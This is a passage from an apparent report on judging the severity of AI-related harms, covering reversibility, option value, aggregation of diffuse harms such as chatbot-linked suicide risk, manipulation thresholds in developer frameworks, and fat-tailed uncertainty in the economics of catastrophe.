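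Readers can more easily check a judgment about reversibility, and replace it with their own, when it is based on recovery time. EGAS (2019), Egypt's state gas company, uses a scale that scores reversibility as 1 if conditions return to normal in under a year, 2 if they take one to five years, and 4 if they take longer or never return. Assessors who might disagree about whether an effect counts as "reversible" can look up how long earlier repairs took. But the scale gives the same top score to a wetland that recovers in six years and a species that goes extinct, so the score needs the number of years written beside it.

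### Option value

Irreversibility can also change what a developer should do now, even when it doesn't change how bad the harm would be. Economists explain this with option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in 1974, as did the French economist Claude Henry. As Sunstein describes it, Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest. If the officials are unsure what the forest is worth but expect to find out, they should count the lost chance to choose differently as a disadvantage of logging.

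Suppose an activity yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 0.3 probability of proving harmful in the second period, in which case it yields no benefit in that period and causes harm of 40, unless someone can stop it first. The developer can start now, or wait one period and learn whether the activity is harmful.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, if someone can stop it | 10 + 0.7 × 10 | 17 |
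| Start now, if nobody can stop it | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | 5 |
| Wait, then start only if it is safe | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |

Starting now is clearly better if the developer can stop the activity, but waiting is better if it can't, even though starting now has a positive expected value. A developer that compared starting now (expected value 5) only with never starting (0) would go ahead, overlooking the option to wait.

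With the same numbers, a reliable way to stop raises the value of the best choice from 7, for waiting, to 17, for starting. The developer should therefore accept a loss of up to 10 to have one, for example by offering the model through its own servers instead of publishing the weights.

If nobody can stop an activity once it starts, a developer has a reason to wait, but other considerations can outweigh it. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12. If the harm were 30 instead of 40, the expected loss would be 9, and starting now would be slightly better. With a harm of 40, starting now is also better if the probability of harm is below 0.25.

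The argument also depends on learning something while waiting. If a developer can find out whether the activity is harmful only by trying it, a developer that waits will know no more in the second period than in the first. Starting in the second period would have an expected value of 7 − 12 = −5, so the developer would never start, and waiting would be worth 0. Starting now, at 5, would again be better than waiting.

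A small trial may be better than both. Suppose the developer runs the activity at a tenth of its full size, and this reveals whether the full version is safe. The trial yields 1 in the first period. In the second, the developer either expands to full size and gains 10, or finds that the trial has caused an unstoppable harm of 4. The expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, nearly as good as waiting for free information. This assumes that the harm shrinks in proportion to the trial, which might hold for a rollout to a few hospitals but would not for the release of a contagious virus.

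OpenAI made a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. After a security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities, it paused one type of training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI gave up some progress for evidence about how the models behave, which is worthwhile if small runs reveal the problems of large ones.

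None of this belongs in the comparison of severity. The damage in the example is 40 whether or not the developer can stop the activity. Being able to stop it changes the chance of that damage and the value of the alternatives. An assessor who raised the 40 to 60 because the activity was unstoppable would count the same reason for caution twice, once in the measure of damage and again when deciding what precautions to take.

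### Irreversible losses on both sides

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein uses the idea of option value to recommend that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under a separate principle for catastrophic harms, he recommends special precautions against the worst case. It helps to distinguish irreversible harms from catastrophic ones, because a small harm can be irreversible, and an economy can recover from a catastrophic financial crash in ten years.

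In the 2008 essay, Sunstein points out that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry irreversible risks, and it can't recover the money spent on cleaner equipment. The judge Richard Posner had argued that early cuts in emissions would make it possible to slow climate change more cheaply later. Sunstein agrees that the losses from climate change justify greater investment, but he thinks a full analysis must also count the irreversible losses from the cuts.

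The same is true of AI. If a medical model would save 100 patients a year, delaying it for a year leads to 100 deaths, which are also irreversible. To defend a delay, a developer has to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, not just call the harm it prevents irreversible.

Sunstein's essay also describes a second idea of irreversibility, from environmental ethics. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that they have lost something unique, which no sum of money can replace. This means that a single figure misrepresents the loss, but he doesn't think it makes the species infinitely valuable. The idea also doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing the loss. He thinks uniqueness fits extinction better than option value does, while option value is the better fit for climate change.

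For a safety threshold, a developer can allow for option value when it chooses precautions. But it should describe a unique loss, such as the destruction of the only records of a language, in the consequence profile, because a reader who sees only the total would not know that the loss had occurred.

### Counting recovery once

The most common mistake with reversibility is probably counting it twice. Suppose a cyberattack destroys a set of large transformers. Replacing them costs $400 million, and the region loses $500 million of electricity supply during the months of repair, for a total of $900 million. If an assessor multiplies this total by 1.5 because recovery is slow, the result is $1.35 billion, which puts the attack above the $1 billion reference level. But the total already accounts for the slow recovery, since the $400 million is the cost of recovery and the $500 million loss is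 that large because repairs take months.

DALYs already account for permanence too, because they depend on duration. An injury with a disability weight of 0.2 counts as 9 DALYs if the victim lives with it for 45 years, but only 0.1 if it heals in six months. Adding points because the victim can't recover would wrongly count the permanence twice.

A short time horizon creates the opposite error. If the assessor counts only the first ten years, the same permanent injury comes to 2 DALYs instead of 9, because the count omits the other 35 years. The horizon for a permanent harm should be long enough to include the whole loss.

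A workable rule is to put the time and cost of restoration into the totals once, then list separately what nobody can ever restore. These entries use three of the invented cases from earlier sections:

| Harm | Time and losses until recovery | What nobody can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day blackout for 5 million people | 48 hours; $3.6 billion of lost supply | About 56 to 110 lives |
| Theft of 2 million medical records | Perhaps a year to secure accounts; $300 million | Ten lives; the secrecy of the patients' diagnoses |
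| Stolen election | Four years if the next vote is fair; no end date if it isn't | Decisions that a later government can't undo, such as starting a war |

The last column doesn't add points to the total. It repeats the lives already counted in the death toll so that readers can see how much of the total is permanent. The lost secrecy of the diagnoses has no standard measure, so it counts toward the total only through the panel's score for the records. The panel should know that this loss is permanent when it scores the records, and nobody should adjust the score for permanence afterwards.

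The recovery times in the column are reliable only if someone will carry out the recovery. Mowshowitz's objection about persuasion applies here, since a harm may disable the people or institutions that were supposed to repair it. The assessor should therefore name who would do the work and check that they still could. Engineers can probably restart a grid after two days, provided that their own communications don't depend on it. The four-year estimate for a stolen election assumes that courts and election officials remain independent of the winner. If the scenario includes their removal, the assessor should replace the estimate with a statement that there is no known route to recovery.

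## Adding up harm spread over many people or years

Diffuse harm, such as the harm from air pollution, consists of many small or scattered losses that don't occur in a single event like a blackout or a gas attack. An AI product with a very large number of users could cause this kind of harm, and the assessor would have to decide whether to add up the losses and, if so, across which people and over how long.

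### A risk of one in ten million

Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users raises each user's yearly risk of suicide by one in ten million.

1. **Added deaths:** 1.2 billion ÷ 10 million = 120 a year
2. **Deaths without the chatbot, at 9 per 100,000:** 108,000 a year
3. **Relative increase:** 120 ÷ 108,000 = 1 in 900, or about 0.11%

The added deaths are more than twice the 50-person threshold in the state AI laws, but they would not show up in the statistics. Chance alone typically moves the yearly number of suicides by about 330, and a recession that raised suicides by 1% would add 1,080.

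A controlled study would not find the increase either. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would have to follow about 140 billion users and 140 billion similar non-users for a year, far more people than exist.

Epidemiologists describe such effects with the attributable fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the exposed group's risk divided by the risk of an otherwise similar unexposed group, then:

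**Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR**

Here the relative risk (RR) is about 1.0011, so the fraction is about 0.11%. About one in every 900 users who die by suicide would have lived without the chatbot, but we can't tell which one from the statistics. In some American lawsuits over toxic substances, courts have looked for a relative risk above 2, because only above that level did the exposure probably cause a given victim's illness. No family could come near that standard here using statistics alone, though a transcript of the victim's conversations with the chatbot might be strong evidence.

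The 120 deaths are also a net figure. If the chatbot contributed to 320 deaths and prevented 200 others, the statistics would show the same increase. The gross figure, which seems to be the one that matters under SB 53, would be 320.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how many chatbot users show signs of a mental health crisis. The last column shows its percentages as numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users Sam Altman reported that month, as cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

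| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

At 1.2 billion users, the same percentages would come to 840,000 people for the first row and 1.8 million for each of the others. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

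OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially and that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate system produces many false positives. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 4,000 other users. It would flag 0.07% of all users, and more than a third of those flags would be wrong.

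The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Many people in distress now talk to a chatbot. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That yearly figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one, but it means many users would show signs of planning even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The data are consistent with ChatGPT causing thousands of crises, causing none, or preventing more than it causes.

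They are more useful for deciding which groups to study. Suppose all 120 added deaths occur in a high-risk group of 1.8 million users, whose suicide rate without the chatbot would be 200 per 100,000. That rate implies 3,600 deaths, so the attributable fraction rises from 0.11% to 3.2%. Researchers would then need about 7 million person-years of data on each side of the comparison instead of 140 billion. That is about four years of data on the whole group, which is difficult but possible to collect.

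A developer can also learn about causation from its own updates. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That estimate doesn't measure what happened to the users, and the clinicians who rated the responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If a developer first released such an update to a random half of its users, it could compare how often the signs of crisis persisted in each half.

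### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

The philosopher Michael Otsuka holds that we should not add up the complaints of many people who each face a low risk of death and weigh the total against one person's certain serious harm. Each of the 1.2 billion users has only a tiny complaint of this kind before the year begins, but by the end of it 120 people have died. Because severity means how bad an outcome is if it happens, the consequence profile should record 120 deaths rather than 1.2 billion small risks.

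It is harder to decide what to do when every victim's loss is small. In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) defends full aggregation, the view that enough small harms are together worse than one death. He argues that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on, until enough mutilations of some kind are worse than one death. If each comparison is true and "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then enough headaches are worse than a death.

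One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting either a link in the chain or transitivity. The last link is the most likely one to reject, but Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. To show the problem with rejecting transitivity, he imagines a trolley driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If each outcome is better than one of the others and worse than the third, every choice is wrong.

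In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) gives a shorter argument based on risk. Most people would prefer one death to five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since those risks lead to five deaths on average. They would also prefer those risks to five million day-long headaches, as people show when they accept the risk of driving to a pharmacy for painkillers. So one death is better than five million headaches.

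One can reply that the driver takes the risk for their own benefit, while a person who dies to spare others a headache gains nothing. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that this distinction is hard to maintain. If we may cure one person's headache at a tiny risk to their life, it seems we may do the same for the next person. After a million such cures, each with a one-in-a-million risk of death, there is a 63% chance that at least one patient has died.

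Anti-aggregation is the opposite view, that we should always help the person with the most to lose, however many others have less at stake. Few people accept this in every case, because it would mean saving one person from death rather than a whole city from paralysis.

T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm take a position between the two. In an example of Scanlon's, a technician at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt it however many people are watching. But he lets the number of people who would suffer the smaller harm count when that harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Kamm similarly holds that some losses are too small to consider when other people have much more at stake.

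Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this idea, known as limited aggregation, into a principle. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
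4. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

On this principle, saving many people from being permanently bedridden can take priority over saving one life, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, reaches a similar position by a different argument, holding that even a theory centred on individuals should take numbers into account in some trade-offs but not others.

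Derek Parfit objected that a policy of ignoring small benefits can leave everyone worse off when it is applied repeatedly, and *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) endorses this objection. Suppose we always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute. In a community of a million and one people, we face this choice once for each person. Everyone ends up with one extra year, but if we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. The objection is weaker when the same people suffer the grave harm each time, because the small benefits then never make up for their loss.

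Tomlin calls another difficulty the anchoring problem. Limited aggregation excludes harms that are too small compared with a graver harm, but it doesn't specify which graver harm to use when a group suffers a mixture. Suppose an unlisted harm kills ten people and gives a million others a week of anxiety, and the reference level is 51 serious injuries. The anxiety probably doesn't count if it has to be comparable to a death, the gravest harm on either side, but it might count if it only has to be comparable to the injuries on the other side.

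Joe Horton presents a related dilemma for limited aggregation. On some versions of the view, two groups can each lose a comparison separately but win when they are combined and compared with the two winners together. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* disputes that this is fatal to the view. But it is awkward for an assessor, who could reverse a verdict just by merging two cases.

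Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve mainly ask whom we should help, while an assessor of severity asks which outcome is worse. Larry Temkin applies limited aggregation to outcomes, but Tomlin explains that this means denying that "better than" is transitive. Totals in DALYs or dollars always rank outcomes transitively, so no choice of weights can express Temkin's view. An assessor who accepts it needs a separate rule about which losses to leave out of the total.

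### The harmless torturers

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a different example, about small contributions to a large harm. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer presses a button a thousand times, and every press increases the victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, until the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button once that increases the pain of all thousand victims by the same unnoticeable amount. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

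Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone. Norcross makes a related point about a person who accepts a long series of tiny increases in electric current. By the last setting the person is screaming, which they weren't at the first, so some of the increases must have made a real difference, even if the person couldn't feel it.

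Unlike the football viewers, each of Parfit's victims suffers a grave harm. Limited aggregation allows adding up many small harms to the same person. An assessor should therefore total what each victim suffers from all sources within the scenario before asking whether the result is too small to count. A thousand slightly misleading replies might annoy a thousand users once each, or convince one isolated user to stop taking essential medicine.

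### Three diffuse harms under each view

The table compares three hypothetical harms with the deaths of 51 people aged 40. It uses the earlier figures of $14.2 million or 45 DALYs per death.

| Harm | Full aggregation | Anti-aggregation | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud takes $15 from each of 100 million people | Worse, since $1.5 billion is equivalent to 106 deaths | Less bad | Less bad |
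| 20,000 people have severe depression for a year | Worse, at 5.7 times the DALYs | Less bad | Probably worse |
| 300 million people trust what they read slightly less | Worse, if avoiding it is worth more than $2.41 to each person | Less bad | Less bad, unless it leads to graver harms |

The verdict on the fraud depends on which reference level the assessor uses. A loss of $15 is about a millionth as bad as a death at these values, so limited aggregation excludes it from a comparison with deaths. But the state laws also have a threshold of $1 billion in property damage or loss, which could consist of small losses to many people. An assessor who excludes the $15 losses should explain why similar losses count toward the $1 billion.

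Most supporters of limited aggregation would probably consider severe depression serious enough to count. But one year of it is 0.658 DALYs, so a death at 40 is about 68 times as large a loss. If the illness lasted ten years, the ratio would fall to about 7, and the case for counting it would be much stronger.

Under full aggregation, the verdict on trust depends on whether each person's loss is worth $2.41. No survey could establish this reliably, given how little the numbers mattered to respondents in the experiment on saving birds. A better approach is to trace the effects of the lost trust. If 60 people die because they no longer believe accurate medical advice, those deaths exceed the reference level on every view, and the assessor doesn't have to price the loss of trust.

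### Separate lists and single incidents

The UK government assesses slow harms separately from acute ones. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term risks, including antimicrobial resistance, biodiversity loss, disinformation and the effects of AI. It defines chronic risks as challenges that erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. The National Risk Register continues to cover acute risks, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response.

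The government decided that probabilistic impact assessments work less well for chronic risks because these are systemic and enduring. It instead used evidence reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how the risks affect each other. This avoids scoring slow declines in a table designed for floods and explosions. But a planner can't easily tell whether antimicrobial resistance is as severe as a major flood, because the two risks are assessed in separate documents that use different methods.

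The UK Government also notes that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious, as when climate change worsens storms. An assessor who includes the extra storm deaths in a profile of climate change should not count them again as a separate harm.

The American state laws exclude most diffuse harms, because the casualties must arise from a "single incident". In the chatbot example, each suicide would probably be its own incident, with one death. One could argue that the release of a faulty update was the single incident behind all 120 deaths. But the closed list of conduct in AGORA's copy of California's statute does not include ordinary conversation.

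The EU Code of Practice accommodates diffuse harm better. It lists public mental health among the examples providers must draw on when looking for systemic risks, and treats a risk that grows with a model's reach as more likely to be systemic. Providers must normally report a death within 10 days of learning that their model led to it, directly or indirectly, and serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days. They may combine similar incidents in one report and must describe any patterns they find. But these duties apply only after someone has connected a death to the model, which is the hardest step when the harm is diffuse.

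### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is a good test of these approaches because its effect on each person may be small while its total effect is large. Suppose a campaign uses an AI model to make each of 40 million voters 0.5 percentage points more likely to switch from candidate A to candidate B. About 200,000 more people switch, which moves the margin by 400,000 votes. This changes the result if A would otherwise have won by 300,000 votes, but not if A would have won by 3 million. The same number of people are manipulated in both cases, so that number alone is a poor measure of severity.

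OpenAI may have stopped tracking persuasion because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, which covers only casualties and economic damage. The sentence in which OpenAI excludes persuasion refers to that definition. Mowshowitz inferred a different reason, that persuasion failed the test of being "instantaneous or irremediable". Under OpenAI's definition, changing the result of an election would not count as severe harm unless it led to casualties or economic losses on a vast scale, however much it damaged democracy.

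OpenAI still addresses persuasion, which its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns to the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an outside safety researcher who found this reasonable because manipulation is hard to test before release and is more amorphous than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also be beneficial. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

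Others thought the decision was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. This is a strong objection to any estimate based on the average user, because a model that barely affects most adults could still do grave harm to a small group, as in the suicide example. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them.

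The EU Code, by contrast, specifies harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. One reason it gives is that such manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. It puts particular emphasis on long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

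The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed this but called the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. The criticism seems fair, because the Code doesn't specify how much distortion is too much. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that providers were still working on the problem when a taskforce of the Code's signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

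Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets an "exploratory" threshold for manipulation. A model would reach it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, leading to additional expected harm at severe scale. Google includes manipulation among the areas where its early research suggests severe risks are most likely. It argues against very costly security for such models because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Even so, it recommends the same level of security as for its chemical, biological and cyber thresholds.

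Google therefore keeps the harm in its framework and considers its slow pace when choosing precautions. That is easier to defend than leaving the harm out, because a slow harm can still be severe. But none of the three estimates how bad large-scale manipulation would be compared with a chemical attack. Their reasons mostly concern how the harm happens, how well anyone can test for it and who should respond.

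### Grouping losses without inflating the total

The assessor should group diffuse losses by common cause, asking whether one safeguard could have prevented them all, as with linked cyberattacks. Suicides that follow the same failure to direct users to help belong together, but suicides, frauds and traffic accidents do not form one harm just because they involve the same chatbot. The causal link also needs some evidence beyond the size of the user base. With 1.2 billion users, an added annual risk of death of 1 in 24 million would cause 50 deaths a year, and almost any very popular product could carry a risk that small.

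The period over which harm is counted matters because any steady harm eventually passes any fixed threshold. If a fault kills 12 people a year, the total passes 50 in the fifth year. The assessor should report the yearly rate and the total for the period in which the fault is likely to persist. For a model the developer will replace after two years, that total is 24. If the developer plans to carry the same fault into the next model, the period should include the time that model is in use.

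The population should include everyone the product affects, unless the rule sets a narrower limit. If 30 million of the chatbot's users live in California, only three of the 120 added deaths each year would occur there. Counting state by state could make the harm look negligible in every state. The assessor should also give the risk per user. A rival chatbot with 10 million users and the same fault would cause one death a year, so its total harm is much less severe even though it is no safer to use.

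Trivial losses need a separate check because a huge population can make their total look catastrophic. Suppose each of the 1.2 billion users spends ten minutes a year mildly annoyed, at a disability weight of 0.1. The total is about 2,280 DALYs, about as much as the loss from 51 deaths at age 40. The weight for such a mild state is very uncertain, and if the true figure is 0.01, the total falls by 90%.

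To guard against this, the assessor can choose a minimum loss per person before seeing the totals, then report the result with and without the losses below it. If the verdict is the same both times, it doesn't depend on the dispute between full and limited aggregation. If the verdict changes, the record should state how large the smallest losses are and why they count. An assessor who counts ten minutes of annoyance should also count ten minutes that the chatbot saves the same user. Leaving out benefits of the same size would make almost every popular product seem severely harmful.

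## Deciding when the severity is deeply uncertain

An assessor may group the losses and fix a time horizon and still not know whether a harm would kill 30 people or 3,000. The assessor has to decide anyway whether the harm is as bad as the listed ones, and the answer can depend on how the decision rule treats that uncertainty.

### What exactly is in doubt

Suppose attackers might use an AI model to corrupt the medication records of a large hospital network. People could be unsure about three things:

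- whether anyone will carry out the attack;
- how many patients would die if someone did, which depends on how soon staff notice the wrong doses;
- how much it matters that thousands of other patients would stop trusting their hospitals.

Whether the attack will happen is a question of likelihood, so it belongs in the risk assessment. The death toll and the importance of lost trust both affect severity. A hospital can estimate the death toll better by running a drill to find out how soon its staff notice wrong doses, but a drill can't show how much lost trust matters, such as how many frightened patients are as bad as one death.

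When panel members disagree over values, the split between them should not be reported as a probability. If half of the members think the whole harm is as bad as 10 deaths and the other half think it is as bad as 200, it would be wrong to report a 50% chance that the harm is worse than 50 deaths.

Uncertainty is deep when informed people cannot agree on the outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. The assessor therefore needs a rule for turning that range into a decision.

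### One estimate, several verdicts

Suppose the attack has happened, and the assessor describes the death toll with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. The median is 30 deaths, with a 10% chance of more than 3,000.

1. **Spread:** σ = ln(3,000 ÷ 30) ÷ 1.2816 = 3.593, where 1.2816 is the 90th percentile of a standard bell curve
2. **Chance of more than 50 deaths:** ln(50 ÷ 30) ÷ σ = 0.142, and a standard bell curve exceeds 0.142 about 44% of the time
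3. **Mean:** 30 × e^(σ² ÷ 2) = about 19,000 deaths

The same calculation gives a 16% chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

| What the rule looks at | Result | Above 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 deaths | No |
| Chance of more than 50 deaths | 44% | No if the rule requires 50%; yes if it requires 5% |
| 90th percentile | 3,000 deaths | Yes |
| Mean | About 19,000 deaths | Yes, by about 380 times |

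The mean is so high because of a few extreme outcomes. Tolls above a million have only about a 1 in 530 chance of occurring, but they account for three quarters of the mean. The toll has less than a 4% chance of reaching the mean.

Many of those outcomes may be impossible. If the network treats only 100,000 patients, at most 100,000 of them can die. The table below shows the mean when the assessor counts every toll above a cap as equal to the cap. The last column uses a power law in place of the upper half of the lognormal curve, with the same median and 90th percentile. Under the power law, the chance of more than x deaths is 0.5 × (30 ÷ x)^0.35.

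| Highest toll allowed | Mean, lognormal | Mean, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,900 | 4,500 |
| 1 million | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| 8 billion | 18,700 | 7 million |
| No limit | 19,100 | Infinite |

Two experts, one using the lognormal curve and the other the power law, could agree on the median and the 90th percentile and still give means that differ by a factor of about 370, even if both cap the toll at the world's population. Yet they would almost agree on the chance of more than 50 deaths. It is 44% under the lognormal curve and 42% under the power law, and none of the caps changes either figure.

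### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the same problem affects climate policy. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls exponentially or faster, as in a bell curve, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly, as in a power law.

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted two probability curves, one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed, to the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For warming of at least 10°C, the thin-tailed curve gave about 7 chances in 10 million, while the fat-tailed curve gave 1.4%, which is 20,000 times as high. Scientists have no experience of such warming, so they can't use it to tell which curve is right.

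Weitzman also had a theoretical reason to expect fat tails, which he set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009):

1. Past data show how much outcomes vary within the ordinary range but include few or no catastrophes.
2. Analysts therefore don't know the true spread of the distribution and must treat the spread itself as uncertain.
3. Averaging over all the spreads that could fit the data makes extreme outcomes more probable and tends to produce a fat tail.
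4. If the loss grows fast enough as outcomes get worse, the expected loss has no finite value.

Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Critics objected that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a disaster, and he replied that infinity was a distraction. An analyst can easily make the answer finite by capping the loss or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where the cap or cutoff is, as the means in the table do.

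Weitzman found estimates of damage equally fragile. Under the formula in a well-known climate model, 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, output would be 44 times today's level instead of 55 times, so the formula makes an almost unimaginable change look mild. Weitzman acknowledged that the model's author had never meant the formula for such high temperatures. Still, an analyst who used it would conclude that catastrophes hardly matter, whatever their probability.

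### Nordhaus's objection and what survives

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus argued that the dismal theorem depends on very strong assumptions. The tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk, and the possible loss must have no limit. The standard formula behind the theorem implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance of a collision. But societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

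Nordhaus also looked for evidence of such tails. He used ice-core records to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, and a firm upper limit removes the infinite result. He then examined falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. If the tail of these falls follows a power law with an exponent of 3, the theorem holds only when a standard measure of risk aversion is at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. This evidence is limited because Weitzman was concerned about events outside past experience, such as 10°C of warming.

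In *Understanding the Improbable*, a review of the later research, Conte and Kelly (2021) agreed that real distributions must have upper limits. But a distribution with a very high limit can behave almost exactly like one without a limit. They concluded that the data could not establish whether losses from climate change have a fat tail.

They also note that a simple sign of a fat tail is that new records tend to beat old ones by a wide margin. Sprint records usually fall by tiny amounts. By contrast, the costliest US hurricane since 1980 did about 10% more damage than the second, which did 44% more than the third. An assessor with a list of past incidents can check for similar gaps, though a short list may contain no extreme event.

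Nordhaus accepted that tails, meaning rare and extreme outcomes, can matter a great deal, and he suggested a way to test whether they do. For example, a planner deciding how far from a fault line people may build could work out the safe distance for earthquakes that happen once a century, then once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. The planner can stop if the distance settles at about 100 metres, but if it keeps growing, it depends mainly on the rarest earthquakes.

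An assessor can test a verdict about severity in the same way, by changing the cap. In the hospital case, this changes the mean number of deaths but not the chance of more than 50, so that chance is a better basis for deciding whether the harm reaches the reference level. The tail still matters afterwards for choosing precautions, because a 16% chance of more than 1,000 deaths could justify much stronger precautions than a toll of 60.

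Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's averaging of the 95th percentiles of 22 studies. In his counterexample, one sample has 10 observations and another has 10,000, and averaging their 95th percentiles gives a figure about 18 times too high. The same problem applies to expert panels, so an assessor should combine the experts' full distributions before calculating the percentile.

### Worst cases and exceedance limits

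Using a reasonable worst case avoids relying on the mean, but many different percentiles could count as reasonable. In the hospital case, the 90th percentile is 3,000 deaths, the 95th is about 11,000 and the 99th is about 128,000. The assessor should state which percentile the worst case represents and use the same one for the listed harm.

An exceedance rule instead limits the chance that losses pass a stated level, as an insurer's return period does. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that AI developers state their risk tolerance in this form. For example, a developer could set a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. When severity is hard to measure, they allow developers to describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

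Their limits apply to risk, so they include the chance that the event happens. If the hospital attack has a 2% chance each year, the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people is 0.02 × 0.44, or about 0.9%. To compare severity, the assessor should use the 44%.

### What RAND could quantify

A 2022 US law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could set back human civilisation. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, severe pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI.

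Geological and astronomical records can be used to estimate how often large eruptions and impacts happen. There are no comparable records for a catastrophe caused by AI, and RAND discussed that risk mainly in words. But this difference mostly affects estimates of likelihood. How many people a supervolcano would kill can't be worked out from how often supervolcanoes erupt, because it depends on how many harvests fail and whether countries share food. The law calls for a new assessment every ten years, so AI developers will probably have to make many decisions before the next one.

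### Robust decision making

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern criticised Nordhaus's approach to climate change on similar grounds. They told The Intercept that "we cannot pretend (i.e., act as if) we know the probabilities". Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND had developed a method for such cases, called robust decision making, which looks for a choice that works tolerably well across many possible futures:

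1. Analysts list the available choices, the uncertain factors and the outcomes that matter.
2. They use a model to test each choice in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding which future is most likely.
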